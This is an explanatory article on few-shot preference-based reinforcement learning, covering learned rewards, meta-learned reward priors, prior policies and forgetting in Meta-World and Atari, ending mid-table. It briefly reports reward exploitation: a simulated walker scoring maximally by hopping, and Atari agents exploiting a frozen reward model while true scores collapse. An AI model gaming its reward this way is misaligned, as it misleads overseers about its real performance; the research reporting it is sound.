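# Using a prior policy when adapting a learned reward function: when it helps and when it biases the resulting behaviour

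## Few-shot preference learning and the places where a prior policy enters

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot arm, from a person's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that a programmer's formula assigns to each step. In the preference-based version, a neural network learns the reward from a person's comparisons of short clips, and the agent practises against that learned reward. Few-shot preference learning aims to use between about ten and a few hundred comparisons per new task, which is feasible only if something carries over from earlier training. This may be a reward, or it may be a policy, which is the rule (usually another neural network) that picks the agent's actions. A prior policy is one that exists before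 the new training starts and plays a part in it. It can greatly reduce the practice needed, but it can also pull the result towards what it already does, whether or not the person wants that.

### An arm and a drawer

Drawer Close, one of the 50 simulated robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, is a convenient example. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), a state is a list of 39 numbers: 18 that describe the current scene, the same 18 from one step earlier, and the three coordinates of the goal, which some experiments blank out. An action is four numbers, three to move the hand and one for the gripper. The policy maps a state to an action, and the reward model maps a state and an action, 43 numbers in total, to a single score. A segment is a short run of steps, say 25, that a person can watch as a clip. A comparison is two segments plus a label for the one the person prefers.

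The reward for this task can also be written by hand, as in *Meta-World* (2019). Its formula gives a constant reward of 10 once the drawer is within 0.065 length units of its target. Before that, the reward combines the drawer's remaining distance, the hand's distance from the drawer, and a term for the gripper. It has no term for the side from which the arm approaches or how hard the arm hits. Gaps like these matter because policies trained by reinforcement learning exploit them. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) describes a simulated walker that earned the maximum score under its hand-written reward while hopping on one leg. About 200 human comparisons were enough to get it walking on two.

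The basic loop comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It runs three processes in parallel. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips from that behaviour and shows them to a person. A supervised learner refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Clips lasted one to two seconds and contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair, so experiments required between half an hour and five hours of human time.

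### From labels to a reward

Write $\hat r_\psi(s,a)$ for the reward model's score of action $a$ in state $s$, with $\psi$ standing for the network's weights. Adding the scores over a segment $\sigma$ gives its return, $R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r_\psi(s_t,a_t)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model for paired comparisons, turns two returns into the probability that a person prefers one segment to the other:

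$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)}+e^{R(\sigma_2)}}$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ equal $R(\sigma_1)-R(\sigma_2)$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose clip A shows the hand pushing the drawer half shut and clip B shows it hovering over the handle. Both last 25 steps. If the current reward model gives A's steps 0.20 on average and B's steps 0.12, the returns are 5 and 3, and the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

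$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+e^{3}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88.$$

Fitting the reward model means choosing weights that make the actual labels probable. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal D$ of comparisons, where $y=1$ if the person preferred $\sigma_1$ and $y=0$ if the person preferred $\sigma_2$:

$$\mathcal L(\psi,\mathcal D)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,y)\in\mathcal D}\Big(y\log P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)+(1-y)\log\big(1-P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)\big)\Big)$$

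If the person picks A, as predicted, this pair adds $-\ln 0.88\approx 0.13$ to the sum. If the person picks B, it adds $-\ln 0.12\approx 2.13$. The gradient with respect to the difference in returns has magnitude 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so a label that contradicts the current reward produces a correction about seven times as large as one that confirms it. This is useful when the label is right. To reduce the effect of mistaken labels, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which would lower the predicted probability of A from 0.88 to 0.84.

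The formula uses only differences in return, so adding the same constant to every step's score changes nothing. More important for few-shot work, the loss covers only the states and actions shown in the clips, but the network also scores all the others. A few dozen comparisons leave out nearly everything the arm could do, and the scores there depend heavily on the initial weights. If those weights are random, the scores are more or less arbitrary. The obvious remedy is to start from weights that already encode something about robot arms and objects.

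### Meta-learning the reward: the 2022 method

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, took those weights from earlier tasks. They reasoned that rewards for different tasks share parts. Opening a window and opening a drawer both involve reaching for a handle and then moving it, so comparisons about windows and drawers should help with doors.

They began with ten Meta-World tasks, each in 25 variations that differ in where objects start and should end up. For each of the 250 variations they recorded behaviour from the scripted controllers that ship with the benchmark, with some noise on the actions: 15 episodes from the right expert, 25 from controllers for other variations of the same task, 10 from the expert for a different task, and 2 of purely random motion. From each recording they drew 6,000 pairs of segments and let the benchmark's own reward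 pick the winner. That makes 1.5 million comparisons, none of them by a human being. (Later papers sometimes put the figure much lower. The recipe itself has lasted: *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) still collects its Meta-World data in a similar way.)

The next step is meta-learning, training a network so that it will learn new tasks quickly. Hejna and Sadigh used MAML, the algorithm that Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. For each earlier task $i$, with its comparisons $\mathcal D_i$, the algorithm makes a trial adaptation by taking one gradient step from the shared weights:

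$$\psi_i'=\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal L(\psi,\mathcal D_i)$$

It then changes the shared weights so as to reduce the loss after that step, summed over tasks:

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\nabla_\psi\sum_i\mathcal L(\psi_i',\mathcal D_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Each trial adaptation used 32 comparisons to update the weights and another 32 to judge the outcome, which roughly matches later use, when a person has answered a few dozen questions. The resulting shared weights need not be a good reward for any single task. Once the hand is on the handle, opening a drawer and closing it need nearly opposite scores, so an average of the two would be useless. MAML only requires that a short step from the shared weights be enough to reach either reward, an aim Finn and colleagues describe as a model that is easy to fine-tune.

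When the new task begins, the policy starts with random weights. Soft actor-critic trains it. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) presents this algorithm as a sample-efficient method that rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing well. The algorithm stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The current reward model rescores each batch when it is drawn, so old experience never carries an outdated reward.

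Hejna and Sadigh paused training every few thousand steps to ask for preferences between pairs of clips. They chose the first round of pairs at random, then looked for pairs on which the predictions of three reward models differed. If the models give clip A a 0.9, a 0.5 and a 0.1 chance of being preferred, the standard deviation is about 0.33 and the pair is worth asking about. If they give 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, it is about 0.02 and the answer would add little information.

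The most distinctive part of the method is that, after each round, the algorithm discards the reward model's adapted weights, returns to the pre-trained ones, and adapts again on all the comparisons collected so far for the new task. It takes up to 40 MAML gradient steps, then switches to ordinary training if the reward model still fits fewer than 95% of the labels. The algorithm returns to the pre-trained weights because MAML prepared them for quick adaptation. Without the reset, several rounds of ordinary updates would move the network away from those weights, and the early comparisons, which came from a poor policy, would have too much influence on the result.

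This method has a strong prior in the reward. Scripted controllers produced the pre-training clips, but none of them acts in the new task, and the new policy has to learn from scratch how to move its hand. Hejna and Sadigh chose this deliberately. They considered adapting a policy directly, but argued that reinforcement learning is a harder optimisation problem than supervised reward learning, so adapting the policy would probably require more questions. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, from the same year, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead meta-learned a policy and used a person's comparisons to adapt it to the new task.

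### What it saved in 2022

Hejna and Sadigh mainly compared their method with PEBBLE, an algorithm by Lee and colleagues that learns each task without data from earlier ones. On six Meta-World tasks outside the pre-training set, Hejna and Sadigh gave their method one twentieth of the largest label budget in the PEBBLE work. The budgets below are Hejna and Sadigh's. The last column multiplies the number of question rounds by the 5,000 environment steps between rounds.

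| Task | Labels, few-shot method | Labels, PEBBLE at full budget | Environment steps by the last question (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | 125,000 |
| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | 310,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 500,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 625,000 |

With these budgets, the few-shot method reached nearly 100% success on almost all the tasks, and on every task except Button Press it matched the final performance of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned no useful policy from the reduced budget. On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, halving the number of labels again made almost no difference.

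A baseline called Init separates the effect of pre-training from that of the adaptation procedure. It starts from the same pre-trained weights but continues with ordinary updates after each round instead of resetting to them. Init generally beat PEBBLE and fell short of the full method. The gap is evidence that the resets help, but Init also drops the MAML-style steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the resets. On a locomotion task where a simulated cheetah had to run at an unfamiliar speed, Init did almost as well as the full method.

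The factor of 20 applies only to labels for the new task. It leaves out the 1.5 million comparisons used for pre-training, which require no human labelling when the old tasks have known rewards but a great deal when they don't. All the labels in the table came from the true reward and contained no mistakes. Sweep Into used 2,500 labels, which is too many to be few-shot in the ordinary sense.

Later work showed more clearly how much the method depends on that pre-training. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reran it with only three source tasks and 100 human labels on each, plus another 100 on the target task, and it did poorly on every task tested, including Drawer Close. The paper was testing its own rival method, but the drop from 1.5 million source comparisons to 300 is enough to explain the poor results. Removing the pre-trained reward model from the rival method slowed early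 learning, though performance caught up later in several tasks. *PrefO2O* concludes that such a reward prior mainly speeds up early learning.

### Real users, and the trouble with Door Close

Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with human feedback. One user, already familiar with the methods and the tasks, gave 36 to 100 answers per policy on four tasks. This took about 22 minutes for the easiest task and an hour for Door Close, including time spent waiting while four policies trained in parallel. Three more users tried a simple reaching task with 48 answers each. All of them got better results from the few-shot method than from PEBBLE, and performance dropped only when a user's answers agreed with the true reward less than 75% of the time.

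The disagreement rule was awkward to use with humans because the pairs on which the reward models disagreed often looked identical on screen, with two arms in almost the same pose. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip questions and, in the Meta-World trials, drew the first half of the questions at random. Later, *SPEAR* (2026) describes a rule that selects only pairs the labeller can probably tell apart, though its labeller is a vision-language model.

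Pre-training also made the clips easier to judge, because a reward model that already rewards contact with objects soon leads the arm to handle the window or the door. For example, one late question in the few-shot Window Close run compared a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's question at the same stage compared two arm positions that were hard to tell apart.

The same preference for contact became a disadvantage on Door Close. With human answers, PEBBLE made no progress on Window Close but real progress on Door Close. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because a door, unlike a window, will shut if the arm simply slams into it. The pre-trained reward encourages the arm to take hold of the handle first, which is slower to learn and unnecessary for this task. In their discussion of limitations, they give this experiment as an example of how pre-training can "over-regularize" the reward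 model, in this case by keeping the learned reward closer to the old tasks than the new labels warranted.

The evidence is limited to one user and two training runs per method, and the paper calls the slamming explanation only likely. Comparing the adapted reward's scores for a clip of a slam and a clip of a grasp would test it directly. The few-shot method solved Door Close with 200 error-free labels, so a moderate number of good labels seems to be enough to overcome the pull toward the handle. The handle-first approach was also not obviously a fault, because the benchmark counts a slammed door as a success but the door's owner might not want it slammed.

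### Four ways in for a prior policy

Suppose a policy already closes the drawer, nearly always from the left, and a new user wants it closed from the right. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied a similar case in *FLoRA*. They pre-trained both a policy and a reward model on Drawer Close, then adapted to 200 synthetic comparisons that favoured closing from the right. Unlike the 2022 method, this approach starts with a policy that can already close the drawer. Such a prior policy can enter the adaptation process in four places.

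The most familiar place for a prior policy to enter is the starting weights. The new policy begins as a copy of the old one, so training continues with an arm that can already find the drawer instead of one that moves at random.

The old policy can also supply the clips that the person compares. Lee and colleagues point out that a random policy covers few states and moves incoherently, which gives a person little basis for judging its clips. Clips from the old policy do show drawers closing, but mostly from the left, and a choice between two clips of drawers closing from the left gives no direct information about closing them from the right.

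The old policy can also enter less visibly, through the reward model's training data, when its behaviour is added to the preference data with labels that no person gave. *Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a student replication of the 2022 method, describes a similar step, in which clean episodes from a separate policy for the new task were added to the adaptation data. Hejna and Sadigh mention a version for pre-training that needs no reward values and automatically labels behaviour from a given task's policy as better than behaviour from any other policy. Applied to the new user's drawer, that rule would directly train the reward model to favour the left-hand approach.

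Finally, the old policy can serve as a fixed reference. A term in the training objective, usually a KL divergence, then penalizes the new policy for departing from it.

In practice these overlap. Anyone who starts from the old policy's weights and then runs the usual loop also gets the first clips from the old policy, perhaps without meaning to.

A prior in the reward and a prior in the policy cause different problems, though the Door Close result might suggest otherwise. A reward that favours the handle will pull any policy towards the handle, even one that starts from random weights. Better labels correct this, whereas more training will, if anything, strengthen the pull, because training turns the reward into behaviour. A policy that starts from the left, by contrast, may train on a good reward function and still try the right-hand side too rarely to learn that it scores well. More exploration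 might help in that case, but more labels may not. The policy also determines which clips exist, however, so a bias in the policy can end up in the reward, where exploration alone will no longer remove it.

### Labels and environment steps

Whether a prior policy is useful depends on whether human labels or environment steps (the single actions the arm carries out while it learns) are scarce, so the two should be counted separately. Lee and colleagues distinguish feedback efficiency from sample efficiency, and Hejna and Sadigh plot their results against both the number of labels and the number of steps.

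In Window Close, 200 labels take between 10 and 17 minutes at three to five seconds per answer, the pace of Christiano's contractors. The last answer comes after 125,000 environment steps, which would take a physical arm about three and a half hours at ten actions per second, and training continues after that. In simulation the number of steps hardly matters, because they cost little money compared with people's time. On a real robot the steps are expensive too, and they wear out the arm.

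The number of labels and the number of steps can change independently, and in the 2022 comparison they did. PEBBLE at full budget and the few-shot method both stopped for questions every 5,000 steps, but PEBBLE asked 20 times as many at each stop. The reward prior cut the labels to a twentieth without shortening the schedule. A policy that can already reach the drawer should mainly reduce the number of steps needed. It reduces the number of labels only indirectly, to the extent that its clips give the person something worth comparing.

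## Starting the policy from existing weights or from scratch

A policy with random weights rarely does anything worth showing to a person. Suppose a user answers 100 comparisons about the drawer, and so watches 200 segments. If a randomly moving arm shuts the drawer in one segment in 1,000, the user will see it shut 0.2 times on average, with an 82% chance of never seeing it. If a prior policy shuts the drawer in half its segments, the user will see it shut 100 times on average. With the random arm, that would take 50,000 comparisons, or about 55 hours at four seconds each.

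A comparison is most useful when only one of the two clips contains the event. If each segment contains it independently with probability $p$, that happens in a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of pairs. Out of 100 pairs, this gives 0.2 for the random arm and 50 for the prior policy. A policy that shuts the drawer in 99% of its segments gives only about two, so a very consistent prior can be nearly as uninformative as a random one. These figures somewhat understate the random arm's usefulness, because the user can also prefer clips where the hand is closer to the handle, and the reward model can learn from those preferences.

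The saving in environment steps can be larger still. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao et al., 2022) illustrates this with a combination lock, a task that rewards only one exact sequence of $H$ actions. With two possible actions at each step, random choice succeeds once in $2^H$ attempts, or about once in a million for 20 steps. A prior policy that picks the right action 90% of the time would succeed about once in eight attempts.

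### Demonstrations and preferences on Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured how much preference learning gains when the policy is first trained to imitate an expert. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent was a network that estimated the value of each joystick action and nearly always picked the highest. Imitation training pushed the value of the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin. The resulting policy then played the game to produce the first 500 pairs of 1.7-second clips for labelling. After the reward model had learned from those labels, the network was trained on the demonstrations again to bring its values into line with the new reward.

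Reinforcement learning then ran for 50 million steps, while another 6,300 labels were added at a falling rate, bringing the total to 6,800. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels in total. In most runs a program, rather than an annotator, supplied the labels by comparing true game scores.

In some runs, the program also added labels automatically by pairing each clip from the initial policy with a random demonstration clip and marking the demonstration as better. The first 500 pairs contain 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels without human work.

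The scores below come from runs with the full schedule. Ibarz and colleagues give no figure for Hero without demonstrations, but more labels did not help there.

| Game | Expert's average | Preferences only | Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 |
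| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

Demonstrations made a large difference in the first four games. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped significantly. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given performance. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, providing all 6,800 labels takes about nine hours, while the demonstrations last roughly 12 minutes for Private Eye and 84 for Q*bert.

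About 1,000 comparisons were also enough for the combined method to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, the clear exception, training on preferences seriously damaged the imitated policy unless the automatic labels were also used. The game gives points so rarely that most pairs of clips are ties, so the reward model probably had too little information to improve on a good starting policy. Automatic labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

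The demonstrations did harm in Enduro, where the expert was a mediocre driver. Extra labels raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. In Breakout, the expert never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the bricks, and the automatic labels lowered the score by marking the expert's play as better than the agent's. But in Pong, the agent learned to win easily even though the expert lost on average. A poor demonstrator is not always a problem, at least when the labels quickly reveal a better way to play.

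These results don't isolate the effect of starting weights, because the demonstrations also stayed in the agent's memory of past experience throughout training, and the imitation loss kept pulling the agent towards them. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed that loss, the score rose in Enduro and fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. So good starting weights alone did not preserve the benefit in the games where the expert mattered most. In Enduro, the continuing imitation loss caused at least part of the harm.

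Imitation was also sensitive to small visual differences. The experimenters made a small error in blanking out the on-screen score, so the demonstrations looked slightly different from the agent's own view, and the agent's scores fell to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations. Copying the policy's weights into the reward model, another possible use of a prior policy, made training unstable.

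The human annotators were contractors with no background in reinforcement learning. Results with their labels resembled those with synthetic labels in most games but were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. They also tried to steer the agent by rewarding apparent progress. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive.

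Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward model was still being updated. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. In the normal procedure, the annotator sees such behaviour in new clips and can mark it down. A high score from a policy trained alongside its reward model is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is accurate for behaviour that policy did not produce.

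### Exploration without a goal, and a menu of policies

Demonstrations need a person who can do the task. Lee and colleagues consider them too hard to obtain, so PEBBLE begins with a period of exploration that uses no task reward. The agent earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{k}\rVert$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the state $s$ among all states in the agent's memory. A hand position the arm has visited thousands of times has close neighbours, so it gets little reward, while the first push on a drawer gets more. The agent then keeps the policy and its stored experience for the preference stage.

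This prior policy has learned a wide range of behaviours without being trained towards a goal. It has not been trained to favour either side of the drawer, so it should cause little anchoring, and its clips are more varied and coherent than those of a random policy. But it has not been trained to shut the drawer either. PEBBLE failed on the reduced label budget in 2022 despite this exploration stage, so varied behaviour did not substitute for knowledge of related tasks.

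ANOLE, the method of Ren and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains one network on a family of tasks, such as running in different directions or at different speeds. The network receives the state and a short vector that determines which task to perform. To adapt to a new user, ANOLE chooses a vector from a pool of candidates without training the policy further. For each candidate, a second network predicts which of two clips a person with that goal would prefer. ANOLE looks for a pair of clips on which these predictions split about evenly, has the person choose between them, and counts the answer against every candidate for which the network predicted the opposite.

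If all answers were correct, ten questions could separate $2^{10}=1{,}024$ candidates. To allow for mistakes, ANOLE gives each candidate a weight equal to the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out while keeping its total number of mismatches within a limit. With ten questions and at most two mistakes, every candidate starts at

$$\binom{10}{0}+\binom{10}{1}+\binom{10}{2}=56.$$

After the first answer, a candidate that predicted it correctly has weight 46, and one that did not has weight 10. A second mismatch on the next question would leave a weight of 1, and a third would eliminate the candidate. Since each question can at best halve the total weight, ten questions can guarantee the right choice among at most 18 candidates ($1{,}024/56\approx 18.3$). The labels contain so little information that nearly all the knowledge of how to behave has to come from the prior.

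In simulation, with ten questions and 20% of answers wrong, this weighting clearly outperformed a simpler rule that discards a candidate after one mismatch. The two did equally well when all answers were correct. A human participant answered wrongly 6.2% of the time, and performance was better than with the simulated user, which made more errors. Ren and colleagues assume that the physics stays the same and only the goal changes.

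ANOLE is completely anchored to its pool of candidates because it must choose the final behaviour from them. If every candidate closes the drawer from the left, the algorithm will pick the one that contradicts the fewest answers.

### How good the prior policy has to be

Theory makes the idea of a good prior more precise. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, study tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Let $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. A prior policy $\mu$ covers an optimal policy $\pi_*$ with coefficient $C^*$ if

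$$\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi_*}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}\le C^*.$$

The coefficient is 1 if the prior already behaves optimally. If the optimal policy always approaches the drawer from the right, the coefficient is at least 100 when the prior does so in 1% of episodes, and infinite when the prior never does.

A learner can simply run the prior policy, record what happens, and compute a better policy from the recordings. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, this takes on the order of $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, leaving aside logarithmic factors. A learner that ignores the prior and explores systematically takes on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. Xie and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than

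$$\frac{H^3S\min\{C^*,A\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

In this setting, the prior policy is worth having only if $C^*$ is smaller than the number of actions, and mixing the two approaches brings no further gain in the worst case. Even an accurate prior can fail this condition because errors compound over an episode. In a 25-step combination lock, a prior that picks the right action 90% of the time has $C^*=0.9^{-25}\approx 14$, so with ten possible actions the bound favours starting from scratch.

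That verdict assumes a learner that tracks its uncertainty about each state and action and deliberately visits the uncertain ones. Neural-network methods for robots mostly explore by adding randomness to their actions instead. Uchendu and colleagues show that simple random exploration can require exponentially more attempts as the task gets longer, as in the lock. Compared with random exploration, even a mediocre prior can save many attempts.

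Their own method, Jump-Start RL, also asks less of the prior. The prior, which they call the guide policy, controls the first $h$ steps of each episode, and the learner controls the rest. At first the guide brings the arm almost all the way to the goal. As the learner improves, $h$ shrinks until the learner controls the whole episode. The condition for this to work is

$$\max_{h,s}\frac{d_h^{\pi_*}(s)}{d_h^{\pi_g}(s)}\le C,$$

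where $\pi_g$ is the guide and the probabilities concern states only. The guide has to reach the places that the optimal policy passes through, but it may choose bad actions there. Under this condition, the shortfall after $T$ episodes is at most on the order of $CH^{5/2}S^{1/2}A/T^{1/2}$. The dependence on $H$ is now polynomial instead of exponential, though doubling $C$ still quadruples the number of episodes in the bound.

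In a simulated grasping task with only 20 demonstrations, Jump-Start RL reached 91% success. A standard learner with the same demonstrations in its memory stayed at 0%, and another method designed for demonstrations reached 33%. With 200 demonstrations the standard learner reached 92%, so the advantage was large only when data were scarce. In a harder version, the arm had to pick up one particular object. A guide that could grasp any object but got the right one only 5% of the time still helped. That guide resembles a policy that can reach the drawer but closes it in the wrong way.

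Often a prior is useful for only part of a task. Xie and colleagues analyse a policy that covers good behaviour up to step $h_*$ and may be useless afterwards. Their hybrid algorithm uses the prior to get that far, explores the remainder systematically, and then improves the early part from recordings. The number of episodes is on the order of

$$\frac{H^2h_*SC+(H-h_*)^3SAC^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is the coefficient for the covered part. With 25 steps, ten actions, $C=2$ and a prior that is good for the first 20 steps, the numerator is $30{,}000\,S$, compared with $156{,}250\,S$ from scratch. The constants that the bounds leave out could change the ratio of about five, but the pattern makes sense: most is gained when the prior handles most of the task and only a short stretch is left to explore.

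When coverage fails, the consequences depend on whether the learner can explore beyond what the prior covers. An algorithm that explores from scratch keeps its guarantee and loses only the head start, but one that relies on old data may never recover. *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (2023) analyses a method that relies on old data and is guaranteed only to find a policy close to the best one within the region those data cover. Its error bound contains a term due to the old data that does not vanish even with unlimited new experience.

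All of these results assume that the learner observes a true reward. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a corresponding analysis for preferences. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, first imitates $n$ expert demonstrations. It then draws a boundary around the imitated policy, at a distance proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and searches only among policies inside it, using comparisons to choose. Regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds of comparison, is at most on the order of

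$$\sqrt{T\log\left(1+\frac Tn\right)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\gamma_{\min}}},$$

again leaving aside logarithmic factors. The quantity $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability with which the expert visits anything. For 100 comparisons, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 makes the first term five times smaller and the second ten times smaller. In simulated control tasks BRIDGE also had lower regret than either imitation or preference learning alone.

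The proof assumes that the demonstrator is optimal for the same preferences that the comparisons express. That is reasonable when one person provides both the demonstrations and the comparisons, but not when the demonstrations show closing with the left hand and the new user wants the right. The boundary would then tighten around the wrong behaviour, and more demonstrations would make it harder to satisfy the user.

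### A good policy with the wrong value function

Training can erase even a prior policy with excellent coverage within the first few thousand steps. Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms train two kinds of network: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates the total future reward of each action. Training shifts the actor toward actions with higher critic estimates, so a good actor with a bad critic will get worse.

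Uchendu and colleagues demonstrated this by training a policy to a medium level of performance, keeping the actor, and replacing the critic with a random one. Training the actor on the new critic's meaningless estimates erased its initial skill. One possible remedy is to run the prior policy unchanged for a while and train the critic on the results, as they did for 100,000 steps in a baseline. But they note that a critic also needs examples of bad behaviour, which a competent policy does not provide.

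A random critic puts the skill at risk, but copying the old critic can preserve the old preference when the policy is being adapted to a new user. The old critic estimates future reward under the old reward function. If that function favoured left-hand closings, the critic will keep rating them highly and pushing the actor towards them until enough training on the new reward has corrected it. The double pre-training on Atari avoided some of this problem because the second round used the newly learned reward.

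### Losing skills before they become useful

A different kind of loss occurs when early training never reaches the situations where the old policy was good. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an arm that can pick up and place objects but cannot open drawers. Its new task is to open a drawer and then move an object. At first every episode ends at the closed drawer, so all the updates concern the drawer. The same weights also control picking and placing, so these updates damage that skill, and by the time the arm can open the drawer, it can no longer move the object.

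A longer version of the experiment used four Meta-World tasks in sequence: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a peg out of a wall and pushing an object around a wall. The prior policy could already do the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch. Adding a loss that kept the policy close to its old actions on stored states from before fine-tuning raised success on the whole sequence to 80%.

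Something similar happens when a prior is good everywhere but slightly wrong. In the video game NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues started from a policy that imitated an expert program and scored about 5,000 points. It rarely left the first level, so training concentrated on that level and performance deteriorated. When they penalized the new policy for departing from the old one in states the new policy visited, the score rose above 10,000. They mention small changes in the reward between pre-training and fine-tuning as a common cause of this problem, and adapting to a new user's preferences is such a change.

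The choice of remedy depends on where the old policy can be trusted. The penalty that worked in NetHack failed completely on the robot sequence, because it also pushed the new policy toward the old one's actions in the first two tasks, which the old policy had never learned. Storing only states from the old training avoided this problem.

In these experiments the old skills remained correct in the new task, but a user's preferences can make an old skill wrong. If a user wants a drawer closed from the right, a loss that preserves the old way of closing it prevents forgetting but also causes anchoring. Ideally the loss would apply to reaching and gripping but not to the choice of side, and that requires knowing in advance which parts of the behaviour the user wants to change.

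### Primacy bias and resets

Old weights can also make a network less able to learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In the paper's most extreme test, a soft actor-critic agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

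In another test, an agent that made nine updates per environment step learned poorly. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new network with random weights, the new network improved rapidly. The original agent had therefore collected the data it needed but could no longer learn from it.

Their remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network periodically while keeping the stored experience. For soft actor-critic, they reset the entire network every 200,000 steps. Performance dropped after each reset and usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Across a set of simulated control tasks, the average score (leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs) rose from 501 to 656. Deleting the stored experience as well badly hurt performance. These resets return the policy to random weights, whereas the reward-model resets in the 2022 few-shot method return to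 pre-trained ones.

A prior policy is, in effect, a large amount of early training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) defines primacy bias as what happens when a network trained on one task ends up worse at a second task than a randomly initialised network. One cause is that weights tend to grow during training. With common optimisers, the relative change from each update is proportional to the learning rate divided by the size of the weights. If the weights have tripled, the same learning rate changes the network only a third as fast. Lyle and colleagues rescale the weights to their initial size and temporarily raise the learning rate again. They report better results in several settings, including reinforcement learning, without the sudden loss of skill that a reset causes.

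*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys more than 50 remedies for plasticity loss and concludes that general regularisation techniques from supervised learning often outperform the specialised ones. Its definition of plasticity loss can also be used as a test, in which the old network and a fresh one are trained on the new task with the same data and number of updates. If the fresh network has the lower final loss, the old weights are a handicap.

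### Using the behaviour without the weights

A prior policy can therefore be useful even when its weights are not. In maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, Uchendu and colleagues compared learners that started as a copy of the old policy's networks with learners that started with new networks. In both cases, the old policy guided the robot through the first part of each episode. Scores are averages over 20 runs, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

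| Maze | Stored steps used to train the guide | Copied weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 100,000 | 22 | 87 |
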